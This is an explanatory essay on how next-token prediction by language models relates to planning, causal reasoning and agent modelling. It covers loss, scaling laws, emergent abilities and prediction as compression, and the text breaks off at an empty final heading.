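# Why next-token prediction on internet text produces planning, causal reasoning and agent modelling

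## The training objective and the abilities it does not mention

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for everything that could come next. Developers train it by running it over an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusting it to give more probability to what actually follows. This first and largest stage of training is called pretraining. The resulting models, some of them after further training, can often steer a line of verse towards its rhyme, work out what would have happened had a character acted differently, and keep track of who in a story knows what. Yet the training score contains no term for planning, causal reasoning or modelling other people. Researchers disagree about why prediction produces these abilities, and about how far it does.

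### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. A separate program, the tokeniser, splits the text into tokens beforehand. In an example from *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), "strawberry" may reach the model as "str", "aw" and "berry". The paper traces the trouble models have had in counting the r's in that word to this step, and likens it to a limit of perception more than of reasoning. The tokeniser is also optimised separately. The common method, byte-pair encoding, merges frequent neighbouring pieces of text to represent text with fewer tokens, and *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) presents evidence that this choice shapes the model's internal representations.

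To get from single tokens to whole documents takes one rule of probability, the chain rule. The probability of a document is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on to the end:

P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

This identity is exact and requires no assumptions about language. A model that gives next-token probabilities therefore gives a probability for every possible document, and adding up its scores on single tokens gives a score for the whole document.

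The score is the cross-entropy loss. The loss at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the score is the average over all positions. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their losses are 1, 2 and 3 bits, an average of 2 bits per token. By the chain rule, the whole text has probability 1/64, which gives the same total of 6 bits. Confident mistakes raise the loss a lot, since a token to which the model gave one chance in a thousand adds about 10 bits to the total. The tokens don't have to be words. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026) uses the same loss for a model that generates jets, the sprays of particles that physicists study in collisions.

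Some of this cost no model can avoid. Take the opening "The food was", and suppose that writers continue it with "delicious" half the time and "bland" the other half. A model that gives each word 0.5 pays 1 bit on average, and nothing could do better. A model that gives "delicious" 0.75 and "bland" 0.25 pays about 0.42 bits half the time and 2 bits the other half, an average of about 1.21. The unavoidable 1 bit is the entropy of the text. The extra 0.21 is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), the price of believing the wrong distribution. Writing P for the true distribution and Q for the model's:

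loss = H(P) + KL(P ‖ Q)

Let P be the true probability of a token given the preceding text, and Q the probability the model assigns it. Then log 1/Q equals log 1/P plus log P/Q. Averaged over text drawn from P, the left side is the loss, and the two terms on the right are the entropy of P and the divergence of Q from P. The entropy does not depend on the model, so lowering the loss is the same as lowering the divergence, as *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) states in a formal proposition.

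The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. The ideal minimiser is therefore the true conditional distribution, which gives the frequency with which each token follows each context. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) gives this result and warns that no practical model reaches it, because data are finite, optimisation is imperfect and the network can express only some functions. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) similarly splits the remaining divergence into the part that would persist even with the best possible network parameters and the part that arises because training did not find those parameters.

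On a real corpus, though, researchers can measure only the sum of the two parts of the loss. Most long passages occur only once, so researchers can't estimate the probability of each continuation by counting. They can still compare the loss with the average entropy of the model's predictions, which measures the model's uncertainty. The two should be about equal if the model is well fitted. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) made this comparison for several sizes of OLMo 2, a family of language models, and found that the average entropy tracked the loss. This is a weak test of how close a model is to the true distribution of text, because a model that ignored all context and knew only how common each token is would also pass.

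### How a transformer learns, and how to look inside it

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a series of layers. The vector passed from layer to layer at each position is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds something to it. Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention copies information from earlier positions to later ones, and the other kind transforms the information already at a position. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

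During pretraining, the model predicts each token from the true preceding text, never from its own earlier guesses, which is called teacher forcing. If the model favoured "bland" but the writer wrote "delicious", the next prediction still starts from "delicious". Gradient descent then works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) explains that each step directly raises the probability of the token that occurred, and the others fall only because the total must stay at one. The update does not mark a sensible alternative as better than an absurd one, so the model can learn that difference only from the rest of the training text, where sensible alternatives appear more often.

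Next-token prediction scores the model on one token at a time, but training on each error also adjusts the computation at earlier positions, because later positions draw on earlier ones through attention. When the model generates text, its own output replaces the true text as input, and a sampling rule picks one token from each predicted distribution.

Training leaves behind billions of weights with no labels on them. Two methods do most of the work of finding out what they compute.

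A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a quantity from the network's internal activations. To learn whether a model keeps track of a chess position, for example, a researcher would record the residual stream while the model reads thousands of games, fit the probe to predict what stands on each square, and test it on games not used in the fitting. Success shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it, and a complex enough probe may do some of the computing itself.

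In an activation intervention, the researcher changes an internal activation, often by pasting in the value from a different input, and observes the output. If altering the supposed representation of one square on a game board makes the model predict moves that suit the altered board, the representation plays a part in producing the moves. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), Ku, Campbell and colleagues compare reading activations to brain recording and changing them to brain stimulation, and argue that only changing them can establish a causal role. The two methods have worked well together on board games. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, report that models trained only on moves can encode board positions in ways that causally affect their outputs, though they think this is most plausible in domains with formal constraints, unlike ordinary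 prose. Interventions can also mislead, for instance by pushing the network into states that no real input would produce, so careful researchers also try changes of the same size in directions that should not matter.

### What would count as planning, causal reasoning and agent modelling

People use "planning", "causal reasoning" and "agent modelling" loosely in everyday speech, and much of the dispute about language models comes from that. The definitions here don't refer to consciousness or experience.

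A model plans when it represents a future outcome and uses that representation to choose what it writes now. It can complete a stock phrase without representing the ending in advance, so a sentence that ends well is not enough to show planning. A proper test is to find an internal state that represents the outcome before the model has written it, replace that state with one representing a different outcome, and check whether the words leading up to the outcome change accordingly.

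Causal reasoning is answering questions about interventions (what happens if someone deliberately changes something) and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different). A falling barometer is good evidence of a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. Someone who knows only that low readings and storms go together will wrongly predict that it does. Test questions therefore need to use cases where correlation and causation give different answers, and those cases must be unfamiliar enough that the model cannot have seen the answers in its training text.

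Agent modelling means representing what another agent knows, wants or can do, and using that to predict its behaviour. Suppose Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, and Ben moves them to a shelf. A reader who represents what Anna knows predicts that she will look in the drawer. A useful experiment changes whether Anna could see the move but not where the keys end up, so that only her knowledge differs between the two versions. Similarly, predicting a weak chess player's moves means expecting some bad ones.

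Planning and agent modelling are defined here partly by what is inside the model, so behaviour alone can only suggest them. Causal reasoning is defined by the model's answers, so good answers to new questions are enough to establish it, whatever produced them. A system may also have an ability but fail a test of it because of how the question is phrased, which Ku and colleagues relate to the old distinction in cognitive science between competence and performance.

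### The objective is not the mechanism

The loss formula defines a good score, but not how the network achieves it. The neuroscientist David Marr made this kind of distinction standard when he separated the problem a system solves from the algorithm that solves it. For example, *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) lists bubble sort, merge sort and quick sort as different ways to sort a list. Someone who saw only the sorted lists could not tell which algorithm produced them. Similarly, a network that predicts the digits after "37 + 48 =" may have memorised the sum or learned to carry. Both methods can give the same loss on text the network has already seen, but of the two, only carrying also works on new sums.

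In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), written for a general readership, Scott Alexander disputes the claim that these systems are "just" next-token predictors. He points out that evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, and that on one influential theory the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input, but a person doing a sum isn't thinking about survival, reproduction or sensory prediction. Similarly, next-token prediction shaped the network, but the network's internal steps need not resemble it. He cites Anthropic's work on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. In his account, the model represents the features it needs as helical curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the curves. Line breaks are tokens, so this is next-token prediction, but one could not have inferred the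 method from the loss.

The distinction between levels answers the "just a predictor" argument well. But a reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten argued that it leaves open whether a model has a world model, or any intelligence, and that seems right. Alexander writes that the inside of an AI's thinking "probably looks like a world-model", but the distinction doesn't support that "probably". A network that reached a low loss by memorising would do the same job with much less sophisticated internal processing. For this reason, Goldstein and Levinstein separate the objection that models were not trained to represent the world from the objection that memorisation and shallow shortcuts explain the behaviour. Only evidence about particular models can settle the second objection.

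The training objective is still informative about how a model will behave. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) started from the training problem and predicted that models would do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability should make no difference. Its experiments supported this. When GPT-4, an OpenAI model of 2023, was asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. It decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. GPT-4 is long out of date and newer models may well do better on both tasks, but the results still show that the objective can be used to make testable predictions about behaviour.

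The same paper counts the prediction task, the training text and the architecture as parts of the problem, and any explanation needs all three. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) compares a hypothetical model trained to answer questions about baseball with another trained to give baking advice. The two models have the same objective but different skills, so the paper concludes that the objective alone explains too little. That is correct, although the difference in this example comes mostly from the training data. It is harder to explain why two networks with the same data and the same loss compute their answers differently.

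### Base models and post-trained models

A base model has gone through pretraining only. GPT-2 and the first GPT-3 were base models, as *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* (If Anyone Builds It) notes. Today's assistants have also gone through post-training, in which developers train the model further on examples of good answers or use reinforcement learning to reward outputs that score well. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) stresses that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so an assistant is not an unchanged predictor with a removable layer on top. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber compare the change to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started to refine it for play. The comparison fits assistants but not base models, which developers optimised only for prediction.

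Products add other components, such as tools, to the predictor. Lin's example is GeneGPT, which connected an existing language model to online genetics databases without changing the model. Because of these tools, GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

Results about planning or causal reasoning should therefore be reported with the kind of model tested. If a base model shows the ability, pretraining supplied it, whatever the mechanism. If only an assistant has been tested, post-training may have created the ability, strengthened it or merely made it easier to see, and telling these apart requires comparing the same model before and after post-training. The GPT-4 that outside researchers could test had already been through post-training, so the letter-counting result shows that an effect of the prediction objective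 survived it. But finding a new skill in that same GPT-4 would not be enough to show that prediction had taught it.

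## How a small fall in average loss can hide a large gain in ability

Most tokens in ordinary text depend on spelling, grammar and common phrases, which a model learns early in training. An inference about what a character knows may decide only one token in a long passage. Because the loss is an average over all tokens, it barely falls when the model starts to predict that token correctly. Some researchers conclude that the abilities people care about most appear with the last, smallest reductions in loss.

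### The argument from the last bits

Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay on GPT-3, is an early statement of this argument. It traces a model's loss through training, measured in bits per character. Before training, the loss is 8 bits. Learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5, learning words to 3 or 4, and learning which words go together to somewhat under 3. At around 2 bits the model's sentences begin to make sense, and further improvements lower the loss only slightly. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", picking "he" or "she" at random adds one bit of loss on the pronoun, but averaged over the sentence's more than 70 characters, this is under 0.02 bits per character. Branwen estimates that subtler errors, such as calling a character dead ten sentences after calling him alive, add less than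 a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

The essay puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character. It argues that the gap between the model and that level consists of everything the model still gets wrong, including cause and effect, common sense and other people's schemes, and it calls these last bits the "deepest".

The argument is sound for a model that matches the true distribution everywhere, since it would have to get these tokens right by whatever method. It is much weaker for a model that is still improving. Text is full of things that are rare and hard to predict but need no inference, such as the birthplaces of minor footballers or a particular newspaper's punctuation habits, and a model could keep lowering its loss for a long time by learning more of them. Branwen raises this possibility under "Reasons for doubt" and sets it aside because GPT-3 had turned out so capable.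 GPT-3's capability is evidence about what that model learned, but it doesn't show that a lower loss had to bring such abilities.

Suppose that one token in 1,000 takes an inference to predict well, and that a model raises its probability for the right token in those cases from 0.25 to 0.9. Its loss on those tokens falls by ln(0.9/0.25), or about 1.28 nats (the nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits), but its average loss over all tokens falls by only about 0.0013 nats. Over ten trillion tokens of text, a compression program that used the better predictions would still save about 2.3 gigabytes. Ten billion of those tokens require the inference, so gradient descent has plenty of examples to learn from. The small effect on average loss is therefore no reason to expect that training won't produce the skill.

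But a model could also lower its average loss by the same 0.0013 nats by memorising obscure facts, if that made it equally confident about a different one token in 1,000. A slightly better sense of style would have the same effect if it raised the probability of every token by 0.13%, for example from 0.5 to 0.50064. The average loss alone can't be used to distinguish these cases. A small fall can hide a large gain in ability, but this arithmetic doesn't show how often that happens.

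Training loss can fall without any useful gain. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) estimated the entropy of individual tokens and found that small models generalised better when training brought their loss close to this estimate but not below it. A model can only get below the entropy by fitting chance details of its training text. Conversely, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that some ways of ordering the same data raise the loss but improve performance on new kinds of task.

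### Scaling laws

Researchers can predict the average loss itself quite well. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and described the results with a formula that people now call the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model they trained on the strength of it:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable weights), D is the number of training tokens, and L is the loss in nats. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training data grows. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. If a model with both would learn the distribution of the text perfectly, E is the entropy of the text.

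The original constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The earlier fit did not match the data, partly because the fitting program had stopped too soon (which the original team confirmed) and partly because the original paper had rounded the exponents too much.

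| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

With the corrected constants, a model the size of Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, should have a loss of about 1.974. Ten times as many parameters and tokens would bring it to about 1.886. Most of this loss is the entropy, E, and only the excess reflects the model's mistakes. The total falls by less than 5%, but the excess falls by more than half, from 0.157 to 0.069. Arora and Goyal (2023) use this point in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* to explain why such small changes in loss can go with large changes in behaviour.

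The size of that excess is uncertain. With the original constants, it would have been 0.227 for the same model, nearly 50% larger. E is an extrapolation, and its standard error of 0.03 is more than twenty times the reduction in loss from the inference in the example above. The formula is also only a description of the data. *Skaling* (2026) presents a modified formula that fits several collections of training runs better than the Chinchilla form and mostly extrapolates better too. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that the law holds for models as small as 4 million parameters, but only for well-tuned ones. No law was visible after trying four combinations of training settings at each size, and getting an accurate one took 256 combinations.

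### Skills learned in order of use

Average loss can fall smoothly even if many of the changes that lower it are abrupt. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network's knowledge and skills come in indivisible pieces, or quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a procedure such as continuing a numbered list. The model assumes that a network has either learned a given quantum or not, that it learns the most useful quanta first, and that how often they help prediction follows a power law, so the k-th most common quantum helps on a fraction of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1).

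The scaling law then follows in a few lines. Suppose each quantum, once the network has learned it, lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens that need it. After the first n quanta, the excess loss is proportional to the combined frequency of all those still missing:

Σ k^−(α+1) over k > n ≈ n^−α / α

This is a power law in n. If every quantum uses the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to N, and the excess loss falls as N^−α. If a network instead needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum, the exponent for data is α/(α+1). The loss curve looks smooth because it consists of many small drops. A skill that few tokens need is learned late and lowers the average loss very little.

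Michaud and colleagues first tested this on an artificial task built to meet the assumptions. It had 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. In each one, the network had to determine whether the number of ones in three particular positions in a string of bits was odd or even. As predicted, the networks learned each subtask abruptly and roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly.

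It is much less clear whether language works this way. The team measured the loss of Pythia models, a family of openly available language models, on each of about 10 million tokens. For some tokens the loss dropped suddenly at a certain model size, but for most it fell at several sizes. The team proposes that most tokens draw on many quanta at once. This is possible, but it also lets the hypothesis fit almost any curve.

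In a second test, the researchers looked for the quanta directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, and grouped together tokens whose errors would adjust the model's weights in similar ways. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The team had measured an exponent of 0.083 for the average loss, which implies that the sizes of the groups should fall off with a slope of about −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is consistent with the prediction, but the test is weak because other slopes also fit. The Chinchilla formula, fitted to different models and with E subtracted, has an exponent of 0.35, which would imply a slope of −1.35, and the measurement fits that at least as well.

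The corrected Chinchilla constants also fit badly with the predicted link between the two exponents. If the exponent for parameters, α, is 0.35, the exponent for data should be 0.26, but it is 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also assumes discrete skills, but in its "Domino" model networks learn them one after another. The number learned therefore grows in proportion to training time, and the exponent for training time equals the one for parameters. This is closer to the published figures, although the paper does not present the Domino model as a full account of scaling. Skills may also depend on each other. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them.

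Several newer theories don't assume that models learn discrete skills. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts how fast the loss falls with more data from two measurable properties of text. These are how quickly uncertainty about the next token shrinks as the context gets longer, and how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance. The predictions agreed well with experiments on two small datasets. Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, derives power laws from the network rather than the text, with separate terms for its width, its depth and the length of training. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and concede that a smooth process may be the simpler explanation. All these theories produce smooth power laws, so the shape of the average loss curve is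 not evidence for any one of them over the others.

### Combinations of skills

Arora and Goyal take the scaling law as given and ask what a lower loss implies about competence. They leave open what skills are and how a network learns them. Their first example is a sentence from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A human reader is certain who "they" are, so the question "Who feared violence?" has zero entropy. A model that gives the councilmen and the demonstrators equal probability has one bit of excess loss on that question.

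The theory assumes that understanding a piece of text takes a fixed number of skills, drawn at random from a large set. It also assumes that Winograd-style multiple-choice questions can test this understanding, and that a model's average loss on these questions closely tracks its excess loss on ordinary text. Competence at a skill is the model's success rate on pieces of text that require it.

Because the links between skills and texts are random, any small set of failed texts must be spread over many skills. The model's errors therefore can't all fall on the same few skills, and most skills have a low failure rate. A similar argument covers combinations of skills. Suppose a model fails on 5% of texts. If we join the texts in random pairs, it fails on at most 10% of the pairs. Each joined text uses twice as many skills, which can be treated as a random collection of skill pairs. The guarantee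 for single skills at a 10% failure rate therefore also holds for pairs of skills at a 5% failure rate. Halving the excess loss makes the model at least as good at pairs as it was at single skills, and halving it again does the same for groups of four. By the scaling law, each halving takes roughly a tenfold increase in scale.

A thousand skills allow more than ten billion groups of four, so a training corpus can't contain examples of them all. A model that is competent at a good share of these groups must therefore be handling combinations it has never seen.

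The theory depends mostly on the assumption that ties the questions to the excess loss, and this assumption has the same weakness as *The Scaling Hypothesis*. If the excess falls because the model has learned more facts or finer style, its answers about who feared violence need not improve. Arora and Goyal prove that questions tracking the excess loss always exist, but the questions in their proof are about whether the next word is on one list or another, which is still next-token prediction. The theory also covers only text from the same distribution as the training data, and it can't predict how quickly the model will improve on different kinds of text.

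In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested the conclusion about new combinations. They drew skills at random from a list of 101 and a topic from a list of 100, then asked chatbots for a few sentences on the topic that used all of the skills. One request was for two sentences about sewing that contained a metaphor, a red herring and an argument of the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q". Language models graded the answers, and people checked samples. Most models at the time struggled with three skills, but GPT-4 did reasonably well with five. The team estimated that at least a third of GPT-4's correct five-skill answers used a combination of skills and topic that was absent from its training text.

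This is decent evidence that GPT-4 could combine skills in new ways, but it only weakly supports the theory. The experiment did not measure loss, so it could not test whether the number of skills a model can combine rises at the predicted rate as loss falls. All the models had also been through post-training, because the test needs a model that follows instructions.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

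In 2022 Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models scored no better than chance while larger ones did well. They called such abilities emergent, and many readers concluded that scaling could produce abilities nobody would predict. A year later Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the suddenness came from the scoring, which can make steady improvement on each token look like a jump on the whole task. If an answer has ten tokens and counts only when all ten are right, a model that gets each token right 80% of the time scores about 11%, and one that gets each right 95% of the time scores about 60%. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* applies similar reasoning to a process of 1,000 steps. If the reliability of each step rises from 99.9% to 99.99%, the chance of finishing without an error rises from about 37% to about 90%.

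Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with equal loss had nearly equal scores, regardless of size or length of training. On eight sets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise.

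To test Schaeffer's explanation, Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions by the probability that the models gave to the right choice, a measure with no cut-off. The threshold remained, so Schaeffer's argument explains some sudden jumps but not all of them. The multiple-choice format can't fully explain the threshold either, because models improved steadily from the start on another set of multiple-choice exam questions, which were about accompanying passages. The team suspected that the two sets differed in difficulty. The threshold loss of 2.2 doesn't carry over to other texts or tokenisers, because loss depends on both.

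### Predicting abilities from loss

More recent work suggests that task scores usually don't improve smoothly as loss falls. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved predictably. On the rest, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear trend. Small choices in experimental setup mattered a lot. Scores on one set of common-sense questions moved up and down in one study but improved cleanly in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Which of two training corpora seemed better at a given loss depended on whether researchers measured that loss on web text or code. The data came from only two projects, and Lourie and colleagues allow that better methods may predict scores more reliably.

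This is compatible with the finding that models with equal loss have equal scores. Loss can determine a model's abilities even if we can't predict them from models with higher loss. Similarly, temperature determines whether water is frozen, but someone who had only measured warm water could not work out the freezing point from those readings. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have the same abilities at the same loss, even when their architectures and tokenisers differ, but adds that those abilities are often hard to predict.

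The condition about the same data matters because models trained on the same text probably pick up facts, style and inferences in much the same order, so the loss shows how far along they are. With different text the order may change. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out that models trained on different data can perform differently on tasks after the same amount of computation, and Arora and Goyal note that models with equal loss can differ somewhat on language tasks. The correlation between loss and ability is real, but it doesn't show that models that reach the same loss in another way would have the same abilities.

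Some researchers no longer rely on the average loss. The method in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) predicts a model's later task scores from its past scores and its losses on individual tokens. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* cites Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), who split the loss by groups of similar examples and found sudden improvements that did not show in the average. In the example where one token in 1,000 needs the inference, the average loss falls by 0.0013 nats, but the loss on those tokens falls from 1.39 to 0.11, which would be easy to see for anyone who knew which tokens to measure.

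## Prediction as compression, and what compression leaves unexplained

A language model's loss on a text is also the size, in bits, to which the model can compress that text, so the small improvement in the earlier example saved 2.3 gigabytes. Many researchers think this explains why next-token prediction produces planning, causal reasoning and agent modelling, because a model can compress text only by finding regularities in it, and many of those regularities come from the people and events behind the text. This explanation is much less secure than the link between loss and file size, which is a theorem.

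### From probabilities to a code

Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, uses a model's next-token probabilities to compress a text into one number between 0 and 1. Suppose a language has only three tokens, A, B and C, and the text is BAC. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the three tokens in proportion to their probabilities of coming first, and keeps B's part. It then divides that part in the same way, using the model's probabilities for the token after B, and repeats the process for each remaining token.

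| Token | Probabilities of A, B, C | Interval kept | Width | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 1/4 | 2 |
| A | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 to 0.625 | 1/8 | 1 |
| C | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.5625 to 0.625 | 1/16 | 1 |

In binary, the numbers in the last interval are exactly those that begin 0.1001, so the encoder stores the four bits 1001. The losses on the three tokens also add up to four bits. A decoder with the same model can recover the text from the number. The number lies in B's part of the first interval, so the text starts with B. The decoder gives B to the model, gets the next probabilities, finds that the number lies in A's part, and so on.

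This works for any text. Each step multiplies the width of the interval by the probability of the token, so the final width is the probability of the whole text. Picking out an interval of width w takes about log₂(1/w) binary digits, which is the total loss. The ends of the interval don't usually fall on round binary fractions, so the code is longer than the loss, but by less than two bits for the entire text. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) encode the string "AIXI", which ends with the interval from 0.322 to 0.341. The loss is about 5.7 bits, and the code takes 7.

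### From a code back to probabilities

A compressor can also serve as a predictor, because a text that compresses to a short code can be treated as probable. To predict the next symbol, Delétang and colleagues added each possible symbol in turn to the text so far, compressed the result, and gave higher probability to symbols that lengthened the compressed file less. The text they generated this way with gzip, a common compression program, was gibberish.

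*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proves that predictors and compressors can be converted into each other when the compressor is monotone, meaning that its codes have the same alphabetical order as the texts they encode. Arithmetic coding has this property. A predictor whose expected loss on a whole text is within δ bits of the minimum yields a monotone compressor within δ + 2 bits of the minimum, and a monotone compressor within δ bits of the minimum yields a predictor within δ bits. Both conversions run in time at most polynomial in the length of the text.

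Order matters because the probability of a next token depends on the total probability of all texts that begin with the current context followed by that token, and there are far too many to add up. If the code preserves order, the codes of these texts form one unbroken block, and a program can find both ends by binary search.

Without that property, an efficient program may be able to compress data optimally even though no efficient program can predict it well. For example, a pseudorandom generator can compute 2n bits from a random string of n bits, and the data can be those 2n bits followed by the original string. A compressor can keep only the original string and recompute the rest. A predictor has to predict the 2n bits first, and no efficient program can distinguish them from random bits, so an efficient predictor's loss exceeds the minimum by at least nearly n bits. The example requires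 one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most cryptographers believe they exist, but nobody has proved it. Mazor and colleagues show that if they don't exist, any efficient, near-optimal compressor yields a predictor that is nearly as good.

They suggest that this explains why predictors made from ordinary compressors do so badly in practice. A simpler reason in gzip's case is that it is a weak compressor. Delétang and colleagues' method also adds a small error at every token, because code lengths are whole numbers of bits and can't represent, say, a 60:40 choice exactly. The theorem is more useful as a correction to the slogan that language modelling is compression. Left-to-right prediction is equivalent to one kind of compression, and the equivalence holds for any predictor, however it works inside.

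### Images, speech and the size of the model

Delétang and colleagues tested language models as compressors on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. The language models compressed the data in pieces of 2,048 bytes, while the standard programs in the table below compressed the whole file at once. The figures are compressed size as a percentage of the original.

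| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| LZMA2 (used by 7zip) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG (made for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC (made for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small transformer, trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Chinchilla 70B, counting its weights | 14,008.3 | 14,048.0 | 14,021.0 |

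The paper's abstract gives better figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% on images and 16.4% on speech, which don't match its table of results. On both sets of figures, a model trained almost entirely on text beat programs designed for pictures and sound. The small transformer more than doubled the size of the images, so training on text is not enough by itself. Chinchilla's advantage seems to come from in-context learning, since its compression improved as it got further into each piece. This is good evidence that it had learned to pick up unfamiliar statistical patterns quickly, but not that it had learned anything about what the pictures showed.

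The last row of the table matters because the decoder also needs the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes, so sending them with a compressed one-gigabyte file takes about 140 times the size of the original file. The small transformer, with only 3.2 million parameters, compresses the Wikipedia text to 17.7% of its original size even when its weights are included.

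The result is different for Chinchilla's own training text, which the model compresses to roughly 11% of its original size even when its weights are counted. Under the corrected scaling law, its loss should be about 1.974 nats, or 2.85 bits, per token. The 1.4 trillion training tokens would then compress to about 500 gigabytes, or 640 with the weights. The original text was about 5,600 gigabytes if a token averages four bytes. Later models predict better. Badger and Neligeorge cite 0.54 bits per byte for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters on a varied collection of text, which is under 7% of the original size before counting the weights.

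### Compression and benchmark scores

Language models that compress text better also tend to score higher on benchmarks. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how many bits per character 31 base models needed to encode web pages, Python code and mathematics papers recent enough that the models were unlikely to have trained on them. Fewer bits went with higher scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. The correlation between average bits per character and average score was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect straight line, and a typical model was about three percentage points off the line. Within each of the three areas the correlation was about −0.95. The relationship held across models with different tokenisers, training data and architectures.

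The team calls this a "universal principle", which goes too far. The correlation was much weaker when the text didn't match the test, for example when they compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages. Even for MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, it strengthened from −0.89 to −0.93 when they measured compression on textbooks instead of web pages. High scores therefore go with low loss on relevant text, not with a general ability to compress. The team also left the Qwen models out of the mathematics fit, because they had apparently trained on some of the test questions and scored better than their compression predicted. Leaving them out was reasonable, but their results show that scores can rise without better compression.

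A correlation across models also doesn't show that better compression causes higher scores. More computation and better data improve both, which would produce the same correlation even if neither affected the other. A more informative experiment would improve compression in one specific way, such as by teaching a model more names and dates, and check whether its mathematics scores changed.

### The ideal predictor and the shortest description

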